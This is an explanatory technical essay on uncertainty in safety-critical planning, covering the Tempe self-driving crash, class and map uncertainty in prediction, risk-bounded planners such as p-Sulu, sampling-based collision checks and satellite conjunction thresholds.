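The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which ATG switched off whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to get past. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

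### The operator's part

The operator was ATG's main safeguard in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

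The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed ATG's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the bend before the crash site. ATG had cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, and it seldom checked video from the operator-facing camera. If emergencies occur at random, an operator who looks down 34% of the time will be looking down at the start of about a third of them.

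### What a single label leaves out

The software's path predictor received one class for each object, with no measure of how uncertain that class was. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a more technical document from the same investigation, explains that the predictor generated several possible paths for each object, but only paths that suited its current class. The software therefore accounted for uncertainty about where a vehicle would go but not about whether the object was a vehicle. The repeated changes of class were good evidence that the class was uncertain, but the software did not use them. Each time the class changed, it discarded the information it had gathered so far.

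The alternative is to keep several hypotheses about what an object is and where it will go, with a probability for each. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne, 2019) proposes a driving system that works this way. Its perception software would pass on the uncertainty in each object's class and shape, its predictor would turn this into a distribution over future paths, and its planner would keep the probability of collision below a set limit. The paper reports no experiment with the system.

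The calculation uses the ordinary rule for adding up probabilities over cases that exclude one another:

P(enters the lane) = sum over all classes of P(class) × P(enters the lane, given that class)

In an invented example, a car's software gives an object ahead the following probabilities.

| Class | Probability of the class | Chance that it enters the lane | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
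| Vehicle | 0.4 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 30% | 9% |
| Bicycle | 0.3 | 20% | 6% |
| All classes | 1.0 | | 15.4% |

If the software passes on only the most likely class, the planner works with a 1% risk that the object will enter the lane. Summing over all the classes gives about 15%. With a limit of 5%, the planner would keep its speed at a risk of 1% and slow down at 15%, although the sensor data are identical. To get the probability of a collision, the planner has to do the same sum over the object's possible paths and check which ones meet the car's path.

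Keeping all the hypotheses also lets the software combine evidence over time. Suppose the object now moves a metre sideways, which vehicles in its position do 2% of the time, pedestrians 40% and bicycles 25%. Multiplying each class's probability by the matching figure and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.04 for a vehicle, 0.59 for a pedestrian and 0.37 for a bicycle. Even if each class's chance of entering the lane stays the same, the total risk rises from 15% to 25%. The Tempe software couldn't make this kind of inference after it changed an object's class, because it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

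The sum is only as accurate as its inputs. If the classifier is overconfident and gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for the same object, the computed risk falls to 3.4% and the car doesn't slow down. The probabilities of entering the lane matter just as much. In Tempe the software predicted that vehicles would follow their lane and "other" objects would stay put, and it assigned no goal of crossing to pedestrians away from crosswalks. If the risk for every class is close to zero, so is their sum, so class probabilities alone would probably not have saved the woman. The software also had to account for people crossing the road there.

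ATG changed both parts of the prediction after the crash. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian anywhere. ATG then ran the recorded sensor data through this version, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. ATG ran this test itself on a crash it already knew about, and the software included other changes.

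A tracker can also keep several hypotheses about which part of a vehicle a lidar or radar reading came from, such as a corner or the middle of a side. A tracker that picks the wrong part will misplace the vehicle and may lose it. *LMB Filter Based Tracking Allowing for Multiple Hypotheses* (2020) compared a tracker that uses one interpretation of each reading with one that keeps several. In simulations with measurement errors of 0.5 to 2 m and 100 trials at each error level, keeping several interpretations reduced the number of broken tracks by 30% to 50%.

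### Experiments with class and map uncertainty

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, came close to testing the Tempe problem directly. They compared two predictors of almost identical design in closed-loop simulations, where the car's choices affect the situations it meets next. HAICU receives class probabilities for every road user, while Trajectron++ receives only position and motion. Both supplied predictions to the same planner, which keeps the car out of the area that another vehicle will occupy with a given probability at each time step.

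When planning eight seconds ahead, the car scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++ on a combined measure of driving quality. The time to collision, a measure of safety margin, averaged 2.5 seconds with HAICU and 1.2 seconds with Trajectron++. When planning three seconds ahead, the driving quality scores were closer, at 0.72 and 0.64. The gap was probably wider at eight seconds because prediction errors had more time to affect the plan.

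The cause of the improvement is less clear, because HAICU was trained with class probabilities but the driving scenarios in the test contained none. Shah and colleagues attribute its advantage to better-calibrated predictions, and it did give more probability to the paths that vehicles actually took. But the two predictors had equal calibration error at eight seconds when it was measured directly. A crude predictor that assumed constant speed and direction scored 0.72, and HAICU's lead over it could be chance, since both scores had standard errors of 0.04. The experiment is stronger evidence that the quality of the predicted distribution affects driving than it is that passing on class probabilities affects driving.

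More of the recent work is about maps. Many research systems now draw the road layout from camera images as they drive, so the position of a lane line or kerb is an estimate. *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024) added a measure of uncertainty to each point on such a map, gave this to the trajectory predictor, and reported up to 15% better accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also gives the predictor uncertainty about what each map element is, and reports consistent gains with four mapping methods and two predictors.

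Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, found that including map uncertainty sometimes makes predictions less accurate. They tested the 2024 method on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, with predictions three seconds ahead. In 52% of cases the car was going straight or turning steadily, and in those cases the average error was slightly larger with map uncertainty (0.349 m) than without it (0.347 m). Map uncertainty helped when the car's motion was about to change, such as when entering a bend. This is plausible because a car's recent motion predicts its path well until the road turns.

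The new method makes predictions both with and without map uncertainty and learns how much weight to give each. It also records how errors in the two directions are correlated, since a mapping system may measure the distance to a kerb accurately but not exactly where the kerb ends. The headline improvement of 23.6% is over the 2024 method, for one combination of mapping method and predictor. The share of predictions that ended more than 2 m from the true position fell from 20.8% to 15.9%. Without map uncertainty it was 17.2%, so the new method improved on that by about 7.5%. With the same predictor, the 2024 method did worse on this measure than using no map uncertainty for three of the four mapping methods.

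### Systems that learn to drive end to end

An end-to-end driving system is a neural network, or several trained together, that turns camera images directly into a planned path. Its parts pass each other features, which are long lists of numbers learned in training, instead of labels such as "bicycle". The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists this design as one of three ways to deal with perception errors, along with removing steps that introduce errors, such as tracking, and giving the predictor explicit probabilities.

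Features can retain uncertainty that a single label omits, but training isn't guaranteed to preserve it. Engineers also can't check the calibration of a probability that the system never outputs, and a planner with a risk limit needs a numerical estimate of risk to compare with that limit.

Some developers of these systems acknowledge this weakness. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write in *UncAD* that most end-to-end systems treat the map they build as certain, which can lead to unsafe plans, especially in sharp turns. Their network outputs a spread as well as a position for each point on the map. The prediction and planning stages receive these spreads, and a final step rejects candidate paths that risk a collision or run through areas where the road edge is too uncertain.

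They added this to two existing systems, VAD and SparseDrive, and tested them on nuScenes. VAD's collision rate fell from 0.23% to 0.17%, and the rate at which its planned path left the drivable area fell from 1.39% to 0.80%. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 0.10% to 0.07%. The gains came later in the planned path. One second ahead, VAD's collision rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, but three seconds ahead it fell from 0.43% to 0.28%.

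nuScenes consists of recorded drives, so a bad plan in this test never puts the car in a worse position for the next plan. Shah and colleagues point out that tests like this hide compounding error. *UncAD* also represents uncertainty about where the road edge is, but the uncertainty that mattered in Tempe was about what was crossing the road.

### Does acting on doubt mean braking for nothing?

A car that reacts to every doubtful detection will often brake needlessly, which ATG was trying to avoid with its one-second delay. Needless braking annoys passengers and can be dangerous when traffic is close behind. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving ATG's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the NTSB didn't say that needless braking caused them. Even with well-calibrated probabilities, if a car slows down for every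 object with a 15% chance of entering its lane, 85 of every 100 slowdowns will be unnecessary.

A car can brake gently for an object it hasn't clearly identified, instead of ignoring it or making an emergency stop. When the Tempe software first changed the object's classification from "other" to "vehicle", 4.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 82 m away. Two seconds of braking at 2 m/s² would have slowed it from 20 to 16 m/s with 46 m still to go. It could then have stopped in about 24 m within ATG's limits on braking and jerk. The remaining 22 m would have allowed more than a second to collect further readings before deciding whether to brake hard. If the object had turned out to be a parked car, the gentle braking would have delayed the trip by a second or so.

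After the crash, ATG removed the delay and told investigators that false alarms had not increased. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop and had changed other parts of the software, so this doesn't tell us much about false alarms at 45 mph.

The experiment by Shah and colleagues gives the objection some support. They multiplied HAICU's covariances by factors from a quarter to five before passing them to the planner. The driving score was highest, at 0.77, when the covariances were cut to a third of their original size. It was 0.73 with the original covariances and 0.64 when they were five times larger. Reducing the covariances to a quarter let the car make more progress along its route but cut the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Multiplying them by five didn't make the car safer, as the time to collision fell to 2.0 seconds, though these averages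 are noisy.

Their planner is also more cautious than the sum over hypotheses requires. It applies the same safety requirement to every predicted pattern of movement, so a turn with a 1% probability gets as wide a margin as one with 60%. Weighting each pattern by its probability would avoid some needless braking, but the car would depend more on those probabilities being right.

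## The p-Sulu planner and its limit on the probability of collision

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) presents the p-Sulu planner, short for Probabilistic Sulu. The planner starts from a single limit on the risk of the whole trip and works out how far each part of the path must stay from obstacles, instead of applying the same safety requirement to every predicted movement. A user can ask it, for example, to reach a goal within 30 minutes with less than a 0.001% probability of failure. It then looks for the optimal path and schedule that meet those requirements.

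The main example for p-Sulu is a small self-flying passenger aircraft, based on a Boeing concept. A passenger wants to fly from Provincetown, Massachusetts, to Bedford and spend 5 to 10 minutes over a scenic area on the way. The aircraft has to avoid a no-fly zone and a storm while the wind pushes it off course. The user can limit the probability of failure separately for different parts of the request. In one version, the chance of missing the scenic area or the destination must stay below 1%, and the chance of entering the no-fly zone or the storm below 0.0001%.

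Planners that ignore uncertainty do badly at such tasks because the optimal path usually runs right along the edge of an obstacle. Sulu, the predecessor of p-Sulu, ignores uncertainty, and in a test with obstacles and two waypoints, its path had a 94.1% chance of hitting an obstacle. With collision limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, p-Sulu found paths with collision probabilities of 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%, estimated from ten million simulated runs of each.

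### Predicting the belief along the path

The planner starts from a belief about the vehicle's current position and speed, which usually comes from a Kalman filter. It predicts the motion with linear equations and adds a random disturbance at every step. If the starting belief and the disturbances are Gaussian, the belief at every later step is also Gaussian, so the planner only has to compute its mean and covariance.

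The predicted covariance would keep growing if the vehicle never corrected its course. The plan therefore includes a simple feedback rule: at each step the vehicle applies the planned command plus a correction proportional to its distance from the planned state. In one dimension, if each correction removes a fraction c of the error and q is the variance of the disturbance, the variance v changes as follows:

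v becomes (1 − c)² × v + q

For the corridor robot, q was 0.01 m² and the standard deviation reached 1 m after 100 steps. If that robot halved its error at every step, the standard deviation would stay below about 0.12 m. The smaller spread lets the planner choose a path closer to obstacles at the same risk. The formula leaves out sensor errors during the trip because it assumes the vehicle knows its actual state when it corrects its error.

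A large correction may also require more thrust than the engines can produce. The vehicle then can't follow the feedback rule, and the predicted covariance is wrong. Ono and colleagues treat this as another kind of failure and reserve part of the total risk for it.

### Splitting the risk over steps and obstacles

For a path of T steps and a risk limit Δ, the chance constraint on collisions is:

P(the vehicle is outside all obstacles at every step from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − Δ

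Computing this probability exactly means integrating over every combination of positions at all the steps, which is far too slow inside a search for the best path. The planner uses Boole's inequality instead. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(collision at any step) ≤ P(collision at step 1) + P(collision at step 2) + … + P(collision at step T)

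The inequality holds whether or not the events are independent. The planner gives each step and obstacle a share of the allowed risk, written δ. If the risk at each stays within its share and the shares total at most Δ, the whole path meets the limit.

Adding up the risks of the steps can waste some of the allowance. If ten steps have a risk of 0.1% each and the collisions are independent, the true probability of a collision is 0.996%, so the sum of 1% is almost exact. But if a collision at one step always comes with a collision at all the others, the true probability is only 0.1%.

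The next step is to turn each share into a distance. Suppose the vehicle passes a straight wall and its position error towards the wall has a standard deviation of σ. The planned path then has to stay at least this far from the wall:

margin = z(δ) × σ

Here z(δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability δ. It is 2.33 for 1%, 3.09 for 0.1% and 4.26 for 0.001%. Once the planner has these margins, it doesn't need to calculate any more probabilities. It finds the best path that keeps the required distances by solving a standard optimisation problem.

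A vehicle is outside a rectangular building if it is beyond any one of the four walls, so the planner picks one wall for each step and requires the margin from that wall only. The number of combinations of walls grows very quickly with the number of steps and obstacles. A search method called branch and bound discards most of them early by showing that even their best case is worse than a plan already found. Even so, computing time grew exponentially as Ono and colleagues increased the number of obstacles from none to three.

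### Moving risk to where it saves most

Suppose a path has ten steps, the position has a standard deviation of 0.2 m at each step, and the total risk limit is 1%. Only one step, at a narrow gap, is close to a wall. Equal shares of the risk would require a margin of 0.62 m at every step, which may be too much for the gap. The planner can instead give the other nine steps 0.001% each, which leaves 0.991% for the gap.

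| How the planner splits the 1% | Share at the gap | Margin at the gap | Share at each other step | Margin at each other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.1% | 0.62 m | 0.1% | 0.62 m |
| Mostly to the gap | 0.991% | 0.47 m | 0.001% | 0.85 m |

The path is nowhere near a wall at the other nine steps, so the larger margins there don't make it any worse. Ono and colleagues call this risk allocation and compare it to a racing driver who cuts close to the wall at a corner, where it saves time, and stays well away from it on the straight. Their planner chooses the path and the shares of risk together. Once the schedule and the walls are fixed and the limit is below 50%, the problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a plan that is only the best among its neighbours.

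The method was tested on 100 problems in which a vehicle had to get past a randomly placed square obstacle in ten steps with a risk limit of 1%.

| Method | Average probability of failure | Average cost | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 s |
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| Counting collisions in 100 random samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 s |

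With equal shares, the planner used only about a fiftieth of the permitted risk, and its paths had a 9% higher cost. The sampling method had the lowest cost, but its plans exceeded the risk limit by a factor of 12.

Ono and colleagues also tried adding a collision penalty to the cost function, without any limit on risk. With a penalty of 10, the probability of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100% depending on where the obstacle was, because in some positions the path that minimized the cost function went straight through it. With a penalty of 100, the probability ranged from 0.9% to 12%. A user who wants a risk below 1% therefore can't know in advance which penalty to set.

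A small change in the risk limit can switch the plan to another route. In an indoor test, p-Sulu took a narrow passage at a cost of 1.21 when the limit was 10%. With a limit of 1%, it took a detour that cost 3.64, and tightening the limit to 0.1% raised the cost only to 3.84. Anyone who accepted the threefold increase would probably accept another 5% for a tenfold reduction in risk, so it makes sense to run the planner with several limits before choosing one.

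### Simulated flights and a space station rendezvous

Ono and colleagues simulated three aircraft flights from Provincetown to Bedford, each lasting 13 to 15 minutes. The planner worked in one-minute steps, and the wind added a random position error with a standard deviation of 100 m at each step. The limit on the probability of entering a no-fly zone was 0.01%. The limits on failing to use the right runways and failing to reach the scenic areas were looser, at 10% each. p-Sulu met all three limits.

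Ono and colleagues also simulated a Japanese cargo spacecraft, the H-II Transfer Vehicle, approaching the International Space Station. The spacecraft starts 5 km behind the station, stops at several points below it, and ends 10 m away, where the station's robotic arm can grab it. Over the last 500 m, it must stay inside a cone so that its laser can reach a reflector on the station. The approach takes 80 minutes, which the planner divides into 40 steps. The researchers chose the risk limits for this test themselves, at 0.5% for leaving the cone and 0.5% for missing a stop.

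| Simulation | Risk limit | Risk with Sulu | Risk with p-Sulu | Extra cost of p-Sulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1, entering a no-fly zone | 0.01% | 37% | 0.0027% | 13.6% |
| Flight 2, entering a no-fly zone | 0.01% | 23% | 0.0026% | 12.9% |
| Flight 3, entering a no-fly zone | 0.01% | 37% | 0.0028% | 11.5% |
| Spacecraft, leaving the cone | 0.5% | 92% | 0.24% | 0.3% |
| Spacecraft, missing a stop | 0.5% | About 100% | 0.29% | 0.3% |

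The two spacecraft rows describe the same plan, so both improvements together took 0.3% more fuel. A third approach in the same test makes this result less impressive. It followed a simple fixed route through the middle of the cone and kept both risks below one in a million. It needed a total velocity change of 8.73 m/s, compared with 7.32 m/s for p-Sulu, or about 12 kg more fuel for a 16.5-tonne spacecraft. For a vehicle approaching a crewed station, the extra fuel seems worth using to cut the risk by a factor of more than a thousand.

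Among the plans within the risk limit, p-Sulu picks the one that minimizes its objective function, with no preference for safer routes. Users should therefore set the limit at the risk they want rather than the highest risk they could tolerate, because the chosen plan's risk is likely to be close to the limit.

Planning took between one and seven minutes for the flights and 11 seconds for the spacecraft. The flight planner is for use before take-off, and Ono and colleagues left faster replanning, for example around a moving storm, to future work. The simulations drew their disturbances from the distributions the planner assumed, so they confirm the planner's arithmetic but don't test whether real wind follows those distributions.

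### Collisions between the checked moments

In the flight plans, the planner limits the risk of collision only at checks one minute apart. At the top speed in the model, 250 m/s, an aircraft covers 15 km between checks. If it enters and leaves a no-fly zone between two checks, the reported risk doesn't include that. In the test with two waypoints, a planned path seems to cut across an obstacle for this reason. Ono and colleagues suggest tightening the constraints, which in effect makes the obstacles larger.

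More frequent checks would catch these crossings but make the bound from Boole's inequality less accurate. Suppose a drone hovers near a wall and at any moment has a 0.1% chance of being too close. The inequality gives an upper bound on the total risk of 1% for ten checks, but a useless 100% for a thousand. The true risk rises far more slowly, because a drone that is too close at one moment is usually still too close a hundredth of a second later, so adding up the risk at each check counts the same mistake repeatedly.

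Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, reduce this double counting. Their simplest bound sums the risks of all the steps, then subtracts, for each pair of neighbouring steps, the probability that the robot collides at both. If ten steps each have a 1% risk, and each neighbouring pair has a 0.8% chance of a collision at both steps, Boole's inequality gives a bound of 10%. Subtracting 0.8% for each of the nine pairs lowers it to 2.8%. Hunter's bound, a more thorough version, searches for the set of pairs whose subtraction lowers the bound most. Their calculation also includes sensor noise by running a Kalman filter inside the feedback loop.

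They compared these bounds with 100,000 simulated runs on each of 100 paths in random surroundings. Boole's inequality overestimated the risk by 40.6 percentage points on average, the neighbouring-pairs bound by 10.3 and Hunter's bound by 8.6. The bounds took an average of 0.01, 0.18 and 2.4 seconds to compute, respectively, while the simulations took 47 seconds. The paths were guaranteed to avoid obstacles only at their planned positions, so many were very risky, and double counting inflates the estimate most on risky paths. In the ten-step test of p-Sulu, Boole's inequality barely overestimated the risk, probably because each path came close to the obstacle at only one or two steps.

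When Patil and Tanaka made the time steps finer, Boole's bound soon reached 100%. The neighbouring-pairs bound also became less accurate, but much more slowly. Patil and Tanaka also cite a method, published by Ariu and others in 2017, that uses the reflection principle to cover whole intervals of time. For a purely random drift that starts from a known position, the chance of touching a straight wall during an interval is twice the chance of being past it at the end. The planner can therefore make one check per interval and halve the permitted share of risk. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, halving the share from 0.1% to 0.05% raises the margin from 0.62 m to 0.66 m. Steering complicates the rule because the drift is no longer purely random.

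### Beliefs that don't follow a bell curve

The margins in p-Sulu depend on the bell curve, especially its tails, but many real errors don't follow one. Han and colleagues instead use a belief's moments, which are averages of powers and products of the uncertain quantities and include the mean and variance. If the disturbances have known distributions, the method can compute the moments exactly even when the vehicle turns. Suppose a robot moves 1 m at a time and its heading is uncertain by 0.3 radians, or about 17°. It seldom points straight ahead, so it advances only 0.956 m per move on average. A linear approximation gives 1 m, so after 100 moves it would overestimate the robot's progress by 4.4 m on average, almost as much as with the 5% wheel slip.

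To get from moments to a risk bound, they use an inequality that holds for any distribution with a single peak. If r is the distance from the mean to the wall and is more than about 1.3 standard deviations, then:

P(error towards the wall ≥ r) ≤ (4/9) × σ² / (σ² + r²)

With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a risk of 1% requires a margin of 1.32 m, compared with 0.47 m for a Gaussian distribution. For a risk of 0.1%, the margins are 4.2 m and 0.62 m. Not knowing the shape of the distribution therefore requires a much larger margin, and the gap widens as the risk limit gets tighter. The inequality also does not apply to a belief with two peaks, such as the position of a pedestrian who may step either left or right.

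Sampling avoids assumptions about the shape of the probability distribution. The planner draws random futures from its model, counts how many end in a collision on a given path, and accepts the path if the count is low enough. If the limit is 5% and the planner allows up to five collisions in 100 futures, a path with a true risk just over the limit would pass more than half the time.

Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *CC-VPSTO*, make the rule stricter. They allow k collisions in N futures, where k is the largest number that satisfies:

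P(at most k collisions in N futures, if the true risk equals the limit) ≤ 5%

For a 5% limit, this allows only 1 collision in 100 sampled futures, or 38 in 1,000. A path whose risk is above the limit then has at most a 5% chance of passing. They point out that a method by Trevisan and others (2025) for robots moving through crowds also uses a fixed number of samples but does not allow for sampling error.

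The number of simulated futures a planner needs rises quickly as the limit on collision probability falls. To show with 95% confidence that a path's risk is below 1%, it needs 299 futures with no collisions. For 0.001%, the limit in the p-Sulu request, it needs about 300,000. A robot that replans several times a second can't simulate that many, so sampling suits limits of a few per cent.

### How the search favours underestimated risks

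The collision-counting rule is valid for a path chosen without looking at the sampled futures, but a planner adjusts the path until it passes the test on those futures. Suppose there are 20 possible paths, each with a true risk of 2%, and the planner tests each on its own set of 100 futures. Each path has a 13% chance of showing no collisions, so there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. If one does, the planner picks it and reports a risk of zero, although the true risk is 2%.

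This is probably why the sampling method did so badly in the p-Sulu comparison. Its plans were allowed to fail in at most 1% of the samples used to build them, but they failed in 12.4% of new ones. Brudermüller and colleagues found a milder version of the effect when they planned a path 100,000 times past an obstacle whose position was uncertain. With 100 sampled futures and a 5% limit on the probability of collision, the planner accepted only paths that collided in at most 1% of those futures, and the average collision rate in new futures was 2.2%. With 1,000 sampled futures, it allowed collisions in at most 3.8%, and the average in new ones was 3.9%. Their planner adjusts only a small set of points that the path has to pass through, which gives it less freedom to fit the samples.

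Their stricter rule offset most of this bias. The share of plans that broke the 5% limit was 5.0% with 100 futures and 5.4% with 1,000, close to the intended 5%. Across all the limits they tried, the share ranged from about 3% to 7.5%. For round robots and round obstacles, they also derived a threshold that is valid for every possible path at once, so the search doesn't affect it. This threshold was too cautious to be practical, since even with 1,000 futures it allowed no plan for limits of 20% or less.

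A simpler remedy is to test the finished plan on new futures. But if the plan fails, the planner will look for another and test that too, and each bad plan has up to a 5% chance of passing. After 20 bad plans, the chance that at least one has passed is as high as 64%. The planner can keep this chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% among the 20 tests, again using Boole's inequality. With a 5% risk limit and no collisions allowed, each test then needs 117 futures instead of 59, which is practical if the number of tests is known in advance.

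Errors in the model cause the same problem for planners that don't use samples. If p-Sulu's model underestimated the wind on one side of a hill, low-cost paths on that side would seem to carry little risk, and the search would favour them. New samples from the same model wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### A robot arm at a conveyor belt

Brudermüller and colleagues also tested their planner on a real robot arm, which had to cross a conveyor belt without touching a box on it. The belt ran at 5 cm/s and reversed at random moments. A camera tracked the box, and about three times a second the planner simulated 100 possible movements over the next three seconds and chose a new path in front of the box or behind it. It could also make the arm wait.

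The researchers ran 70 trials at each risk limit. With higher limits, the arm crossed faster and generally hit the box more often, although collisions stayed rare even at very high limits. The arm had fewer collisions with a limit of 20% than with 10%, most likely by chance, given so few trials. The experiment shows that the method is fast enough for a real robot. It doesn't show how the method performs with a wrong model, because the researchers programmed the belt's random reversals and gave the planner the same rule.

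They ran 1,000 simulations in each of three settings, with four or five moving obstacles, and had no collisions with limits of up to 5%. A planner that avoids only the average predicted path of each obstacle was about as risky as their own planner with a limit of 80%, and in the hardest setting both collided in half the runs. An average path can be a poor guide because the obstacle may never follow it. If the box on the belt is equally likely to go left or right, its average position is in the middle.

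### Plans that depend on what the robot sees

The feedback in p-Sulu always steers the vehicle back towards the same planned path, so p-Sulu can't make a plan such as "look into the corridor and take the other way round if the floor is wet". A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can represent such plans. It models a system whose true state is hidden, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for the sensor readings that follow. A solution is a tree that gives the next action for every sequence of observations. In a chance-constrained POMDP, the probability of failure over the whole tree has to stay below a limit.

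Suppose a corridor has a 10% chance of a wet floor. A robot that crosses it falls 20% of the time if the floor is wet and 0.1% of the time if it is dry. The risk of crossing without looking is 2.1%, so a limit of 1% would force the robot to take a long detour every time. Suppose the robot can also use a camera at the entrance that detects 95% of wet floors and never raises a false alarm. If it takes the detour only when the camera detects water, and the detour has a 0.1% risk of a fall, the total risk is about 0.2%. The robot then meets the limit and still uses the corridor 90% of the time.

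Pedro Santana, Sylvie Thiébaux and Brian Williams published an algorithm for such problems in 2016, called RAO*. It computes the risk of a plan from the end of the tree backwards. If r is the probability that the robot has failed at the current step, given its belief, then:

risk from here on = r + (1 − r) × average risk after the next observation

The average weights each observation by its probability, assuming that the robot hasn't failed yet. Computing this average for every possible tree would take far too long. With five actions and three possible observations per step, there are more than 500 billion sequences after ten steps. RAO* explores the most promising branches first, using optimistic estimates of the reward and risk still to come. It drops any branch that would exceed the limit even on the optimistic estimate.

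p-Sulu works directly with continuous positions and speeds, whereas RAO* needs a finite list of states, actions and observations. RAO* is therefore better suited to choosing between routes than to computing the exact distance from a wall.

### Replanning and running out of safe plans

Many robots get a similar benefit with less computation by making a simple plan, carrying out the first part and then planning again. But this can break the overall limit. Suppose a robot plans ten steps ahead with a 1% limit and replans after each step with a new 1% limit. If each plan spreads its risk equally, every step has a risk of 0.1%, and the total over 100 steps is 9.5%. If each plan allocates the whole 1% to its first step, the total is 63%, the same as with a separate 1% limit on every step.

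To keep to one limit, the planner has to subtract the risk it has already taken. If the limit is Δ and the robot has survived a step with risk r, the limit for the rest of the task is:

new Δ = (Δ − r) / (1 − r)

With a limit of 1% and a first step that used 0.4%, this leaves 0.602%. The robot doesn't get the 0.4% back by surviving.

Brudermüller and colleagues don't keep such an account, since their limit applies separately to each plan. Their simulated robots still collided less often than the limit allowed. The researchers attribute this to planning five seconds ahead but carrying out only the first quarter of a second, so the robot avoided most of the danger in each plan by replanning. They also prove a guarantee for a single replanning step, but it assumes that a future which causes a collision on one candidate path nearly always causes one on all the others. This is plausible only if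 the candidate paths are very similar, and it would not hold for an arm choosing between the front and the back of a box.

Even with correct accounting, the planner may find no plan within the limit. Suppose an acceptable plan has a risk of 1%, and there is a 5% chance that a gust will push the vehicle towards a wall. The risk of continuing is 15% after a gust and about 0.26% otherwise, which gives the overall risk of 1%. If the gust occurs, every available plan may break the limit.

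The system needs a fallback in these cases, such as stopping or taking the lowest-risk path. Brudermüller and colleagues don't guarantee that a safe plan will always exist, and they recommend capping the number of attempts and then switching to a backup controller. The robot arm could usually wait for the box to pass, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. Loose bounds make the problem worse, because a planner that overestimates risk may reject the only safe path.

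### When the assumed spread is too small

All these guarantees depend on the model, and risk allocation can make a plan more sensitive to model errors. In the ten-step example, suppose the true standard deviation is 0.3 m instead of 0.2 m. With equal shares, the margin of 0.62 m at the gap gives a collision risk of about 2%. With the optimised margin of 0.47 m, the risk is about 6%, which is six times the limit for the whole path. If the standard deviation is 0.2 m as assumed but the position estimate is 0.3 m off towards the wall, the risk at the optimised margin is about 20%.

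The wasteful equal shares had therefore provided some protection against model errors. p-Sulu removes that protection along with the waste, at the step where the vehicle is closest to the wall. An operator who doubts the model can restore some protection by assuming a larger standard deviation, measured from the vehicle's past errors if possible. With an assumed value of 0.3 m, the optimised margin at the gap would be 0.70 m, which is more than equal shares originally gave.

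## Satellites that manoeuvre when collision risk passes a threshold

Several times a day, software compares the predicted orbits of working satellites with those of tens of thousands of other tracked objects. When it predicts a close pass, which operators call a conjunction, it computes the probability of a collision. If that probability is above the operator's risk limit, the satellite moves out of the way. In the p-Sulu examples, underestimating the spread of the position error made a plan look safer than it was. With satellites, a very large spread can also make a conjunction look safer than it is, even when the spread is correct.

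### From tracking data to a collision probability

The US Space Force keeps the main catalogue of objects in orbit and screens it every eight hours for conjunctions, or close approaches. Software fits an orbit to each object's tracking data, then propagates the position and its covariance to the moment of closest approach. Screening typically finds conjunctions about seven days ahead. The uncertainty grows the further ahead the software predicts, partly because solar activity changes the drag from the upper atmosphere. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) puts the usual uncertainty at hundreds of metres, rising to kilometres more than a week ahead.

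Most encounters are so fast that the relative path of the two objects is practically a straight line. The calculation therefore needs only the plane at right angles to that line. The software adds the two position covariances and draws a circle around the collision point, with a radius R equal to the combined radius of the two objects. The collision probability is the share of the belief about their relative position that lies inside this circle. If the standard deviation σ is the same in both directions and much larger than R, and d is the estimated miss distance, then:

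P = (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

This is the area of the circle multiplied by the height of the bell curve at the collision point. In practice, uncertainty about position is seldom the same in both directions. In NASA data on 76,225 conjunctions, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues found that the variances in the two directions often differ by several orders of magnitude (*Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, 2025).

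An early manoeuvre can be small, but most conjunctions turn out to be harmless once more tracking data arrive, so operators usually wait until a day or two before closest approach to decide.

### Thresholds and Starlink's manoeuvre counts

In its handbook for satellite operators, NASA (2026) recommends a manoeuvre if the probability of collision is above 1 in 10,000 when the operator must decide whether to commit to one. It also recommends one if the estimated miss distance is smaller than the two objects' combined radius. The manoeuvre should cut the probability to about 3 in a million without pushing any other conjunction above the threshold. NASA's analysts start paying attention at 1 in 10 million. The handbook describes "broad convergence" on 1 in 10,000 across the industry, and an unofficial tutorial, VectraSpace's *Collision Prediction*, gives the same figure for ESA.

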